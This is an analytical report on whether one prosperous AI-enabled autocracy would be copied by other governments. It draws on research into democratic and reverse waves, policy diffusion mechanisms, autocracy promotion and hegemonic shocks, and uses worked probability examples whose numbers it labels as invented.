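# Would one successful AI-enabled autocracy be copied by others?

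## The question and the argument for contagion

Forms of government have often changed in many countries at about the same time. One possible reason is that rulers, and people who hope to rule, copy what seems to work abroad. An autocracy that relies on artificial intelligence might be copied in the same way. Suppose a state of thirty million people lets AI systems run much of its policing, censorship and administration. Software matches faces on camera footage to a national register, catches critical posts before they spread, and issues building permits in an afternoon. The president still holds elections, but no serious opponent gets onto the ballot. For ten years the economy grows at 7% a year and the country sees no serious unrest.

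Other governments could respond to such a regime in different ways. An interior minister in a neighbouring dictatorship might order the same cameras and change nothing else. A prime minister in a shaky democracy, tired of losing in court, might copy the whole arrangement. Some governments would probably do nothing, and a few might become alarmed and tighten the rules on their own police. Contagion here means that the first regime's success leads others to copy it by choice, so that more such regimes arise or existing ones last longer. Deliberate export is a separate route, though it may spread the same tools. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes one example, Xi Jinping's July 2026 offer to help other countries develop AI and to train thousands of practitioners across the developing world.

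An AI-enabled autocracy is a regime whose rulers escape effective elections and checks, and rely on AI for a substantial part of their control or performance. A dictatorship that only uses AI for a chatbot in its tax office does not qualify, and neither does a democracy whose police misuse AI. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in use in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight and the pooling of administrative data for law enforcement, under both democratic and autocratic governments. Such practices can occur under any government, but the contagion question is about whole regimes.

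Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a more extreme case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, and that AI-enabled autocracies would lack this restraint. The definition above would cover that case, and also a regime that still needs many police officers but relies heavily on AI to direct them.

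One mid-sized AI-enabled autocracy would mostly harm its own citizens, who could still hope for exile, foreign pressure or an eventual change of leadership. If dozens of governments followed, fewer countries would be left that could help. Amodei describes one possible end point, a world of autocratic spheres in which no power can overcome the others and each represses its own population. The spread of AI-enabled autocracy could also raise the probability of an existential catastrophe, which writers on the long-term future define as human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. For instance, rulers who hear no criticism might handle dangerous technologies badly. The spread would then be an existential risk factor, even if it were not an existential catastrophe itself.

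### Waves and reverse waves

Political scientists usually discuss the spread of regimes in terms that Samuel Huntington made popular. *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (Houle, Kayser and Xiang, 2014) quotes his definition of a wave of democratization as a group of transitions to democracy within a given period that significantly outnumber transitions in the opposite direction. In a reverse wave, transitions towards autocracy significantly outnumber those towards democracy. *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington, 1991) identified three waves of democratization and two reverse waves since the 1820s. The first reverse wave began when Mussolini came to power in Italy in 1922. The second began in 1960 and included many Latin American coups. The third wave of democratization started in Portugal in 1974 and was still under way when Huntington wrote.

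The number of waves depends on how one counts them. Doorenspleet (2000), in *Reassessing the Three Waves of Democratization*, objected that Huntington had tracked the percentage of the world's states that were democratic, which can fall without any democracy ending. Between 1957 and 1972 the number of democracies rose from 30 to 37, but their share fell from about 32% to 27% because decolonization raised the number of states from 93 to 137, and most of the new ones were authoritarian from the start. Doorenspleet therefore counted transitions, excluding new states and countries such as Norway and the Netherlands, which lost their democracies to German occupation and recovered them in 1945. Doorenspleet also required near-universal suffrage, which moves the start of the first wave from the 1820s to the 1890s.

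| Phase | Huntington's dates | Democracies at the end (Huntington) | Doorenspleet's nearest period | Transitions to democracy | Transitions to authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 1820s–1926 | 29 | 1893–1924 | 16 | 0 |
| First reverse wave | 1922–1942 | 12 | 1924–1944 | 3 | 7 |
| Second wave | Allied victory–1962 | 36 | 1944–1957 | 15 | 3 |
| Second reverse wave | 1960–1975 | 30 | 1957–1976 | 16 | 18 |
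| Third wave | from 1974 | still rising in 1990 | 1976–1994 | 58 | 16 |

On these counts, the second reverse wave more or less disappears, with eighteen transitions against sixteen, which Doorenspleet calls trendless fluctuation. The first reverse wave remains, but with only seven transitions against three. History before this century may therefore offer only one clear reverse wave, and a small one, from which to learn about autocratic contagion. Houle and colleagues add that transitions to democracy cluster more finely than three long waves would suggest, in regional bursts such as Africa's between 1990 and 1994. Scholars also disagree about what started the waves. *The Authoritarian Origins of the Third Wave* (2025) attributes the third wave to the exhaustion of right-wing repression rather than to growing liberal resistance.

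Copying is only one possible reason that democracies fall in waves. Huntington listed seven factors behind the reverse waves, including economic setbacks, polarization and foreign conquest. The last was "reverse snowballing", in which the fall of democracy in one country encourages its fall in another. But Huntington also thought that each reverse wave had lead countries, whose new kinds of dictatorship antidemocratic groups elsewhere tried to emulate. These were Italy and Germany between the wars, then Brazil and Argentina in the 1960s and 1970s. The hypothetical AI-enabled autocracy would be a lead country in this sense.

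### Where the world stands

A successful AI-enabled autocracy would appear in a world already moving towards autocracy. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates every country with the help of thousands of experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, which either hold no multiparty elections for the executive or hold ones that are not free and fair.

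The report also tracks whether countries are becoming more or less democratic. It counts a country as autocratizing when small yearly falls in its score on an index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1. In 2025, 44 countries with 41% of the world's population were autocratizing, the highest share on record. Only 18 countries, with 5% of the population, were moving toward democracy. An autocratizing country can still be a democracy. The 44 include the United States and the United Kingdom, which Nord and colleagues still class as electoral democracies.

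The average level of democracy also depends on the weighting. It has fallen back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, and to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population. Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted figure because democracy is about people. The equally weighted figure is probably the better guide to contagion, since governments decide whether to copy and a large country makes that decision only once.

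The number of autocratizing countries has fallen from a peak of 50 in 2021, but Nord and colleagues warn against treating this as much of an improvement. Russia and Türkiye left the list because their rulers had already completed the shift to autocracy. Nord and colleagues also present evidence that the present wave is longer and broader than that of the 1930s. But the V-Dem Institute's founder, Staffan Lindberg, has observed, according to the site Re: Russia, that it is moving much more slowly than the waves of the twentieth century and is usually less violent. The fall in the number of democracies, from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, is consistent with a slower wave. In Huntington's first reverse wave the number fell from 29 to 12, although the two counts use different criteria, so the comparison is rough. None of these figures measures the role of AI or whether countries copied one another.

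### The argument in five premises

The idea that a successful high-tech autocracy would draw imitators is older than modern AI. In 1991, Huntington mentioned a possible "electronic dictatorship" that would rest on control of information and the media, though he did not call it likely. In the same article, he warned that if China grew rich under authoritarian rule and extended its influence, it would significantly weaken the democracies around it.

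The analyst Nicholas Wright argued in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2018 that AI would give authoritarian states an alternative to liberal democracy for the first time since the Cold War ended. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (Wright 2018) says most political theorists had long believed that governments could either repress their people and stay poor or free them and gain the economic benefits. Wright thought AI breaks this link because it offers large and economically advanced countries a plausible way to make citizens rich while keeping control of them. Wright also thought the copying had already started. A passage in Democracy Digest's *AI prompts new competition* reports that several like-minded countries "have begun to buy or emulate Chinese systems", and compares the coming contest to the one between liberal democracy, fascism and communism.

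Statements from 2026 emphasize imitation less. Amodei expects AI-enabled repression in states to which China exports surveillance technology, a claim about supply. Sania and colleagues write that digital authoritarianism is spreading globally and point to the international market for surveillance tools and to weak oversight. Asmolov (2026), in *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates*, comes closer to Wright by asking how authoritarian ideas about governing AI spread across borders, though copying rules for AI is narrower than copying a form of government.

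Put together from these pieces, the full argument for contagion needs five premises:

1. An AI-enabled autocracy succeeds, and people in other countries can see that it does.
2. They credit the success to its form of rule.
3. Elites elsewhere want the same for themselves.
4. Those elites are able to build it.
5. Their attempts produce autocracies that last.

Success here means growth and order together, for long enough that luck seems an unlikely explanation. Economic theory allows for it. Gomes (2026) modeled a government that invests in digital surveillance to keep power, and found that deep autocracy and a fast-advancing AI frontier can coexist in the long run if the surveillance works well. If it works badly, AI technology declines in the model, and output and welfare fall. For others to copy the regime, they must also be able to see its success, because a regime can prosper without outsiders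 noticing or publish figures they do not believe.

The argument also requires observers to credit the hypothetical state's growth to its form of rule. That growth might instead come from oil, a young workforce or AI tools that a democracy could have bought just as easily. An observer who thinks so will draw no political lesson. Some observers do draw one from China's progress. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels 2026), for example, is subtitled "Open societies are at a disadvantage."

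The third premise refers to elites and not the public because a democracy can end without public support. Huntington noted that people in or near power have ended almost all the democracies that did not fall to foreigners, mostly through coups by the army or by the elected leader. Houle and colleagues likewise note that an elite can end a democracy by its own decision, while democratization takes both popular demand and a decision by the elite to give way. So the argument can succeed even if most citizens abroad find the example repellent. Elites may also want something other than what the admiring headlines describe. *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, by the political scientist José Kaire (2026), suggests that new AI firms whose success depends on the leader could give an autocrat a new base of support. That would leave the autocrat less constrained by the party officials and military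 officers who might otherwise mount a coup. A ruler who cared little about growth could still want this.

A country's ability to copy the system depends on money, computing power, skilled staff and officials who will feed it honest data. Wright's claim concerned large, economically advanced countries, so it does not necessarily apply to the mid-sized state in the hypothetical or to poorer states that admire it. A copied autocracy also may not last, since a leader could cancel elections and install surveillance cameras, then lose power to the generals two years later.

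The premises do not all work on the same scale. The original success happens, or fails to happen, once for the whole world, and without it nothing follows. Wanting, building and keeping such a regime happen country by country, so that even a weak effect can add up. Let $p_i$ be the probability that country $i$ becomes a lasting AI-enabled autocracy if the example exists, and $q_i$ the probability if it does not. The expected number of additional regimes is then

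$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i).$$

If the example raised the probability of an AI-enabled autocracy by three percentage points (an invented figure) in each of 100 countries, it would produce three extra autocracies on average, even though the risk of copying in any single country would look remote. A government that would have built the same system anyway does not count as extra, however closely its system resembles the original.

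The effect might not appear in a count of autocracies. There are already 92, and many of the governments most likely to copy the example are among them. If these governments copied it, the total would stay at 92, but their rulers would become harder to remove.

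## Emulation told apart from export, pressure and shared crises

Suppose the AI-enabled autocracy has prospered for five years when a neighbouring government installs the same cameras, passes a similar censorship law and stops holding competitive elections. This could be contagion, but the neighbour may instead have taken the cameras because the seller lent it the money, or cancelled the elections because of a recession that hit both countries. The added probability $p_i - q_i$ excludes the effect of the recession, which would have happened anyway, but still includes the effects of any loans or threats from the first regime, which are not contagion.

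### What counts as diffusion

Diffusion is a broader term than emulation. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of liberalism, use it for cases where government decisions in one country are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". International organizations or private bodies may pass the influence on. The article concerns free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century, but the definition would fit autocratic policies equally well. The article's null hypothesis is that each government decides independently. For example, twenty dictators might buy cameras in the same decade only because cameras had become cheap.

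Cheap cameras would be a common shock, an event that pushes several countries the same way without any of them copying another. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, borrows Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, reacting to the rain and not to each other. Gunitsky adds that a few may put theirs up because they see other people doing it. Similarly, in 1989 the Soviet Union gave up its claim to intervene in Eastern Europe, which made revolution possible in many countries at once, and each success then encouraged dissidents elsewhere.

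Gunitsky calls the effect of such great-power upheavals "vertical diffusion". Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, distinguishes common shocks from diffusion because governments can respond to a shock independently of each other. Starke's usage fits the definition by Simmons and colleagues better. The distinction matters for contagion because a wave of new autocracies after a depression might involve no copying.

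Diffusion also need not make countries more alike. Starke points out that some governments may copy a foreign policy while others treat it as a warning and do the opposite. If two neighbours imitated a prosperous AI-enabled autocracy and two others banned face recognition in public places, all four would have responded to the same example. For the two that banned it, $p_i - q_i$ could be negative.

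### The routes from one country to another

Simmons and colleagues divide diffusion into learning, emulation, competition and coercion. Learning happens when foreign experience changes a government's beliefs about how to reach a goal or which goals to pursue. An interior minister who sees that cameras shortened protests abroad has learned about means. A president who concludes from another country's ten years of growth that order matters more than elections has changed goals. The president's lesson is much more likely to end a democracy. A government can update its beliefs carefully in either case and still misread what happened abroad.

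If governments learn from each other, a policy should spread faster when it visibly works. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found some evidence of this in treaties that protect foreign investors. Developing countries were more likely to sign them in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with incoming investment.

A government may also copy a foreign regime without checking its results. Bader and Loughlin (2026), in *Soft power beyond liberal democracy*, describe admiration as copying a model out of respect for the authority behind it. Simmons and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call emulation. In their account, policymakers often cannot tell which policy is best, so they follow experts, international norms or countries they regard as their peers. Many poor states ratified treaties on welfare rights that they had no money to honour, and ratification led to higher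 welfare spending only in developed countries. An autocratic equivalent might be a government that builds a police command centre but has nobody trained to run it.

Competition spreads a policy by changing what rival countries gain or lose by adopting it. If one country attracts data centres by letting an AI system approve permits without court review, its rivals may drop court review too, even if they would have preferred that everyone keep it. Simmons and colleagues expect this mainly between economic equals that want the same investors or customers, and only where a policy affects trade or investment fairly soon. They see stronger signs of it in the spread of markets than in the spread of democracy. So competition probably does little to spread a whole form of government, though it could plausibly spread parts of one. This copying still counts towards contagion because nobody forces the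 rivals to act.

Coercion, as Simmons and colleagues define it, ranges from military force to inducements such as loans. A powerful state, or an organization acting for it, changes what a weaker government stands to gain or lose. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher has to identify the coercer, show that it favoured the policy and find how it exerted influence. If the suspected coercer is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the countries that adopted the policy should be the ones that depended most on IMF money. Even then, a government may have wanted the policy all along and welcomed the loan conditions because they helped it justify the policy at home. Export occurs when a regime deliberately uses loans, sales, training or pressure to spread its own institutions or tools.

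### Where the vocabularies conflict

Authors define these words differently, which makes findings easy to misread. Elkins and Simmons, in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005), reserved "diffusion" for processes marked by "a certain uncoordinated interdependence", and divided these into adaptation and learning. This definition excludes coercion, in which one government imposes its choice on another. A year later, Simmons, with Dobbin and Garrett, included coercion. Gunitsky notes the disagreement and sides with the broader usage, and Gilardi's handbook chapter *Transnational diffusion* also includes coercion among its four classes of mechanism. A claim that autocracy "diffuses" within a region may therefore include regimes imposed by invasion, depending on the author's definition.

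The term "coercion" is also used loosely. Simmons and colleagues apply it to Gleditsch and Ward's finding that democracy spreads within regions because democratic groups in neighbouring countries strengthen would-be democratizers, though most people would call that help.

"Emulation" is probably the most confusing term. Simmons and colleagues treat it as an alternative to learning, but here it means all voluntary copying, including learning. What they call emulation falls mostly under admiration in this report. They concede that it is hard to separate from learning, because a government that learns only from a few familiar countries behaves much like one that imitates them.

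Ambrosio's *Authoritarian Norms in a Changing International System* uses another pair of terms, the logics of effectiveness and appropriateness. An E-International Relations essay, *Authoritarian Difussion and the Failure of the “Colour Revolutions” to Spread*, takes the same pair from a framework Ambrosio published in 2010 and applies them to the post-Soviet states. It argues that autocratic diffusion helped stop a series of popular uprisings from spreading, although domestic conditions also mattered.

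Effectiveness corresponds roughly to learning. Appropriateness concerns what governments regard as legitimate, which covers more than what they admire. Ambrosio thinks autocratic methods are spreading partly because they succeed and partly because democracy has lost legitimacy, as democracies have come to doubt themselves and autocratic great powers have grown more confident. A prosperous AI-enabled autocracy could influence even a politician who doesn't respect it, just by making it less shameful to end free elections.

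### The dispute over "autocracy promotion"

Writers often call any help that one autocrat gives another "autocracy promotion". In *The problem with autocracy promotion*, Tansey objects that scholars have documented plenty of outside support for autocratic rulers but have not shown that it amounts to a coherent policy of spreading a type of regime. Tansey would use the term only when the outside actor clearly intends to bolster autocracy as a form of regime and is motivated in significant part by an ideological commitment to autocracy itself.

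Much of what people call autocracy promotion would fail at least one of these conditions. A company may sell cameras to a dictator simply to make money. A monarchy that bails out a neighbouring ruler because it fears unrest on its own border may well want the dictatorship to survive, but its motive is security. The same goes for a democracy that funds a friendly autocrat in return for a military base. Copying that a government starts on its own falls outside the definition because no foreign government has done anything. *Disentangling Authoritarianism and Illiberalism in the Context of the Global States System* similarly warns about "authoritarian internationals" that, although autocratic regimes do affect world politics, it is often unclear whether they act with a shared purpose.

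Critics reply that a test this strict captures only a small part of how autocratic practices now cross borders. It excludes, for example, the lawyers, consultants and publicists whom autocrats pay to work for them. Motives are also hard to observe. Bader and Loughlin, writing about propaganda, advise analysts to set aside moral judgements about the sender's intentions and study how the audience responds.

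Tansey's definition is probably the right one for deciding whether a government is campaigning against democracy. It is less useful for predicting how many autocracies will follow a successful one, because a surveillance system works the same way whatever its seller believes. Export here therefore means a deliberate effort to spread institutions, methods or tools, whether or not the exporter believes in autocracy.

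### Attraction and copying

Bader and Loughlin separate three stages: what a regime does to attract foreigners, how particular audiences see it, and what their governments then do. Discussions of a regime's appeal often skip the second stage and assume that publicity leads to influence. For Bader and Loughlin, attraction lies in how the audience sees the regime. A foreign television channel that nobody believes attracts no one, however much it costs, and a regime may attract people it never tried to reach.

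Attraction is not enough for diffusion, they argue, because a leader who wants to copy a foreign system still has to get past courts, coalition partners and ministries with interests of their own. The public can also resist. In the 2010s part of Malaysia's elite promoted large infrastructure projects with China, but concern grew about debt, transparency and sovereignty, and Malaysia suspended and renegotiated some of the projects after the 2018 election. So the third premise of the argument for contagion, that elites want such a regime, could be true in many countries that copy little.

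A policy can also spread without attraction, since a government under pressure may adopt one it dislikes. Countries can arrive at similar policies independently, for domestic reasons. Bader and Loughlin cite Buzogány's finding that domestic politics explains Hungary's path after 2010 better than diffusion from Russia does, even though Putin's Russia appealed to illiberal Hungarian politicians.

Polls about whether people like a foreign country are therefore a poor guide to whether others will copy it. A police chief can loathe a regime and still think highly of its riot tactics. Bader and Loughlin would count this as attraction, though only to the tactics, because learning from a practice involves judging it favourably. They report that scholars mostly attribute autocratic diffusion in this century to rulers' narrow interest in survival, and much less to the appeal of ideas, but they add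 that researchers have yet to test this properly across regions.

### How to tell diffusion from its appearance

The order of events is usually the easiest thing to check. A foreign model must predate even the early drafts of the decision it supposedly inspired. Starke describes how Kurt Weyland used timing in a study of Latin American countries that followed Chile in privatizing pensions. In most cases the World Bank and the IMF backed the reforms only after they were under way, which counts against the theory that these organizations started the spread of reforms. Timing can rule out an explanation but can rarely prove one, because countries may act one after another in response to the same problem, as people put up umbrellas when it rains.

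Evidence of contact is stronger. Weyland learned in interviews that Helga Salinas, the budget director at Bolivia's finance ministry, had heard a conference speech by José Piñera, the architect of Chile's reform, and then talked with him over lunch. Salinas called the meeting an eye-opener. Bolivia went on to consult Chilean experts extensively and adopted the Chilean design. This testimony is unusually good because it comes from someone who worked on the decision and can say when the idea arrived. Most officials are less forthcoming because they like to take full credit for a reform, and some deliberately hide where it came from.

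Similar texts or designs can be evidence of copying when there is no testimony to it. Starke cites a finding by Sharman that policymakers sometimes copied foreign legislation together with its errors. Two parliaments might independently decide to restrict foreign-funded charities, but they would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same clause. Looser resemblances are weaker evidence, because many governments with the same problem will choose the same obvious solution. The lack of a match does not rule out diffusion, because governments adapt and rename what they borrow.

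All this evidence is relevant to what would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe directly. Earlier trends and comparisons with other places can suggest an answer. Andrew Karch studied Massachusetts, Oregon and Virginia, three American states with quite different populations and politics. Similar bills in five policy areas appeared in all three almost simultaneously. Karch compared state policy trends before and after those topics became prominent in national politics, and found that the bills came afterwards. Without the national debate, the three states would probably not have acted at the same time.

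These methods are better at showing that diffusion happened than at showing why. Starke quotes Lee and Strang's complaint about studies of Australia, which borrowed from British civil service reforms. Australia might have looked to Britain because of colonial history, close political ties or economic competition, and more detail about the British reforms would not reveal which. Starke is a little more hopeful, and suggests tracking how particular decision-makers' beliefs change over time. If an official became more confident in a policy after seeing its results, that would be evidence for learning over imitation. Such work is slow, though, and researchers can usually do it for only a few countries.

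### Four cases

A state might buy a surveillance system with a loan from the seller. The loan is an inducement, so the purchase involves export, but the buyer may also have learned from the seller's success. These two influences are hard to separate. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of the purchase is 2% with neither a successful example nor a loan, 4% with only the example, 3% with only the loan and 10% with both. The example alone adds two percentage points and the loan alone adds one, but together they add eight. The other five points depend on having both, so crediting them to either one would be arbitrary.

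If records showed that the ministry asked for this system before anyone offered finance, that would point towards learning. If the ministry took whatever the lender would pay for, and let the system decay when the money ran out, the loan would be the better explanation. Bader and Loughlin warn that such evidence is hard to get for Chinese surveillance technology, because the transfers are secretive and many of the buyers were becoming more autocratic anyway. The purchase might also be selective borrowing, in which a government adopts the technology without changing its form of rule.

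If a parliament passes a law that matches a foreign one word for word, and the two countries have had no contact, the text is close to conclusive evidence of diffusion. Contact helps to prove copying, but copying does not require it, since anyone can download a statute. With no lender, adviser or threat involved, this is a very pure form of emulation. A careful researcher would still check whether both parliaments took the wording from a third source, such as a model law drafted by a regional organization.

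A parliament's records can help show why it copied a foreign law, which the law's wording cannot reveal. Committee papers comparing several countries' laws and their results would suggest learning, while speeches about joining the ranks of a respected power would suggest admiration. Dates also help, because a parliament that copied the law a month after it passed abroad could not have learned much from its effects.

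A president who praises a foreign model while negotiating aid has not yet copied anything, so there may be no diffusion to explain. Bader and Loughlin advise treating such praise with caution. Leaders flatter their patrons, and Chinese media like to quote foreigners who admire the Communist Party's achievements. The praise would be stronger evidence of emulation if it continued after the talks failed or appeared in cabinet minutes the donor would never see. The evidence would be stronger still if the president adopted parts of the model that the donor had not asked for and that reduced the president's support at home.

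Even if the president later introduces a policy that resembles the model, its origin would still need checking, because the idea may be older than the president's interest in the donor. Bader and Loughlin note that other donors and international organizations may have proposed some apparently Chinese development policies before China became a major player in the field.

Two neighbours that declare emergencies in the same month of a pandemic are most likely reacting to the pandemic. If infections had reached similar levels in both countries when they acted, the shared crisis is enough to explain both declarations. Copying is more plausible if one government acted days after the other with hardly any infections, while countries elsewhere with equally mild outbreaks waited.

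Comparing the contents of the two decrees would probably be more informative than comparing their dates. The pandemic can explain why both governments closed their borders, but not why both decrees let the president rule without parliament indefinitely and punish journalists in identical words. In that case, the later government would have copied much of its decree, even though the pandemic accounted for the timing.

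## How success abroad becomes a reason to copy

When an AI-enabled autocracy prospers, elites elsewhere have to judge how much of its prosperity to credit to its form of rule. Economists often describe such judgments as Bayesian updating, in which a person starts with a probability that a claim is true and raises it after seeing evidence that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

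### What one success should change

Suppose the ruling parties of two countries are considering the claim that AI-enabled autocracy works, meaning that it would bring growth and order to most countries that adopted it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Both parties start by giving the claim a probability of 0.2. Both also think that if the claim is true, the foreign state had a 0.8 chance of prospering. They disagree about its chances if the claim is false. The first party has noticed the state's gas fields and young workforce, and puts them at 0.4. The second party expected the state to stay poor, and puts them at 0.1. With $s$ for this last probability, Bayes' rule gives

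$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times s}.$$

The first party's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the second party's rises to 0.67. If each party would gain as much from a copy that worked as it would lose from one that failed, copying makes sense only when the probability is above 0.5, so only the second party copies. The two parties have seen the same success and disagree only about what would have happened without the model. Success is therefore more persuasive when it comes from a state that nobody expected to prosper than from one with obvious advantages.

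The gain from success and the loss from failure are rarely equal, though. If a leader would lose $L$ by failing and gain $G$ by succeeding, copying is worthwhile when the probability of success exceeds $L/(L+G)$. A prime minister who expects to go to prison after the next election has little to lose. If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold falls to 0.25 and even the first party's estimate is high enough. For a popular president who risks a coup, the loss might be three times the gain, which would raise the threshold to 0.75, and neither estimate would justify copying. So the same foreign success would mostly tempt leaders who were already in trouble.

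An elite may also doubt that the foreign case applies at home. Suppose the second party sees a 50% chance that its own country is too different for the foreign success to be relevant. Its estimate of the probability that the model would work at home is then halfway between 0.67 and 0.2, or about 0.43, so it no longer copies.

### Hegemonic shocks

*From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky, 2014) argues that elites learn most about rival forms of government from hegemonic shocks, the sudden rise or fall of a great power, which credibly reveal how effective regimes are. Most governments claim to be doing well, and in good years many of them are, so ordinary growth figures don't show much about whether a system is good or just lucky. A world war or a depression strains rival systems at the same time, and the results are hard to fake. In the example above, such a shock would lower $s$, because a badly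 run state is unlikely to come through it well.

Gunitsky identifies two other ways a shock can spread the winner's regime. The winner can impose it by force (coercion) or reward governments that adopt it (influence or inducement). *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Gunitsky's later book *Aftershocks*, gives examples of both. The Soviet Union coerced Eastern Europe in the late 1940s, while the United States used the Marshall Plan to induce Western European countries to choose democracy over communism. Emulation, the third mechanism, explains much of the enthusiasm for democracy in Europe after the First World War, when the American model had just done surprisingly well.

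Gunitsky tested the theory using yearly data on countries from 1900 to 2000. He measured how democratic each country was by its score on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (least democratic) to +10 (most democratic). The main explanatory variable was the change in a leading state's share of the power held by all the leading states, based on an index of national capabilities. The models also controlled for income, growth, regime history, the share of neighbours that were democracies and recent transitions among them, to separate the effect of great-power shifts from ordinary spread between neighbours.

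The results mostly fit the theory. *Robustness Checks*, the statistical supplement to the article, includes a version of the analysis that averages changes in power over five years and compares each country with itself over time. Assuming that shares run from 0 to 1, a gain of ten percentage points for the United States over five years goes with a rise of about 0.2 points in other countries' democracy scores. An equal gain for the Soviet Union goes with a fall of about 0.5 points, and for Nazi Germany with a fall of about 0.6. These averages are small, but they could come from a few large changes. Across 100 countries, an average fall of 0.6 points totals 60 points, the same as four democracies losing 15 points each.

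The German result is the most relevant to autocratic contagion, but it is also the least secure. It rests on 521 observations, against 6,945 for the United States. When the model uses one-year changes in power and includes each country's democracy score from the previous year, the American and Soviet effects remain clear, but the German estimate is only 1.4 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance. The larger samples also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. Every country in a given year faces the same change in American power, so thousands of observations reflect only a handful of great-power upheavals. The tests also measure only the level of democracy, so they can't show whether a country that became less democratic was adopting fascism or another kind of dictatorship.

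### Objections to the theory

In the roundtable, the political scientist Kyle Lascurettes questioned whether shocks always come before the waves they supposedly cause. The Soviet Union scored higher than the United States in the mid-1980s on the capability index that Gunitsky uses. Its steepest decline came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had begun to fall, and losing those governments helped weaken it. Gunitsky accepted that Soviet reforms had caused the shock, but replied that its effects on other countries resembled those of earlier shocks. His reply explains what started the upheaval better than it explains whether the shock came before the wave. A similar problem could arise with AI-enabled autocracy, since a country that sells its system to many imitators would gain power from being copied.

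Lascurettes also doubted at first that Germany's recovery in the 1930s counted as a hegemonic shock, because Germany never overtook the United States. Gunitsky's evidence that the Nazi model won prestige abroad partly persuaded him. But he asked whether foreigners might sometimes badly misread which regimes succeed. A misreading can be enough for a model to spread, since elites act on what they believe. The mistake would matter later, when the copies didn't bring the success that elites expected.

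David Edelstein, the other reviewer, asked how anyone could recognize a shock while it was happening. Gunitsky answered that people at the time did recognize the shocks of the last century. Edelstein also wondered whether nuclear weapons and the memory of two world wars have made sudden changes in the ranking of great powers less likely. Gunitsky conceded that the argument will not apply to this century if there are no sudden great-power crises. But he thought a gradual Chinese rise might still become sudden, perhaps through an economic crisis that discredited democracy.

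A more basic problem is that a country may join the winning side without thinking the winner's system is better. In *Weight of Geopolitics*, Kagan (2016) points out that democracy spread among Greek city-states when Athens was strong and oligarchy when Sparta was, and asks whether liberal ideas triumphed after the Cold War partly because of the power behind them. According to *Democracy, Development and the International System*, great powers can affect the resources and strategies of democratic and authoritarian factions in their client states. The share of liberal democracies is highest when democratic great powers dominate, as after the Cold War, and lowest when authoritarian ones do, as under the Holy Alliance of the nineteenth century. Patronage could produce this pattern even if nobody changed their mind about which system works.

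Gunitsky's regressions cannot separate emulation from inducement and coercion, because a rising share of world power makes a state more impressive, richer and more dangerous at the same time. His case studies help more. He thinks emulation drove most of the democratic wave after the First World War, since the United States was largely unwilling to promote regimes directly. This is probably the best evidence for emulation among the great-power cases. But many of the new democracies were new states, formed from collapsed empires, that needed some kind of constitution. An elite that already runs a functioning democracy would need a stronger reason to replace it. Gunitsky also says that the mix of the three mechanisms varies. The fascist wave, for example, began with inducement and emulation and ended in violent coercion.

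The hypothetical state of thirty million people is not a great power and could not coerce or pay many governments. If other countries copied it, that would be much clearer evidence of emulation than if they copied a superpower, but Gunitsky's theory gives little reason to expect many to do so. If a great power became an AI-enabled autocracy and then pulled ahead of its rivals, coercion, payment and emulation could all play a part. More countries would probably follow, though only some of them by choice.

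An elite comparing two systems could also move towards autocracy because its opinion of democracy had fallen, even if no autocracy had improved. Gunitsky argues that America contributed to democracy abroad in the twentieth century mainly through its example, and less through direct promotion. He therefore worries more about the United States losing its reputation as a successful democracy than about it becoming less active abroad.

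### Learning from other countries' growth

In *Research Interests*, an annotated list of publications, the political scientist Michael Miller describes a test that uses economic performance instead of great-power rank. *Democracy by Example?* (2016) covers 172 countries from 1820 to 2010 and finds that democracy spread more when it was more strongly associated with economic growth across the world. Miller calls this a major source of democracy's historical advance. He attributes it to perceptions, since democracy seems to offer greater advantages at home and abroad when democracies do well.

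Miller's result suggests that autocracies last longer when democracies do relatively badly, but it does not directly show that elites end democracies for this reason. The people learning from foreign examples may also differ, since a protest movement that reads about prosperous democracies wants something different from a president who reads about a prosperous dictatorship.

If governments respond to the average performance of autocracies, one success would have little effect. Suppose the world's 92 autocracies grow at 3% a year on average (an invented figure). If one of them speeds up from 3% to 7%, the average rises by only about 0.04 percentage points. A mid-sized state could then prompt widespread copying only if observers gave it far more weight than one case in 92 deserves, or if early imitators also succeeded and raised the average further. A success in a country as large as China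 would move the average much more if observers weighted countries by size.

The average record is also not very favourable to autocracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, which uses data from 1960 to 2010, estimates that a country that becomes a democracy has about 20% higher GDP per head after 25 years than one that stays undemocratic, or roughly 0.7 percentage points more growth a year. By contrast, an economy growing at 7% a year nearly doubles in ten years, and visitors can see the new railways. The benefit of democracy shows up only in statistical comparisons of many countries, and an earlier review of such comparisons had concluded that the effect was negative or null, so a well-read minister could have doubted it in good faith.

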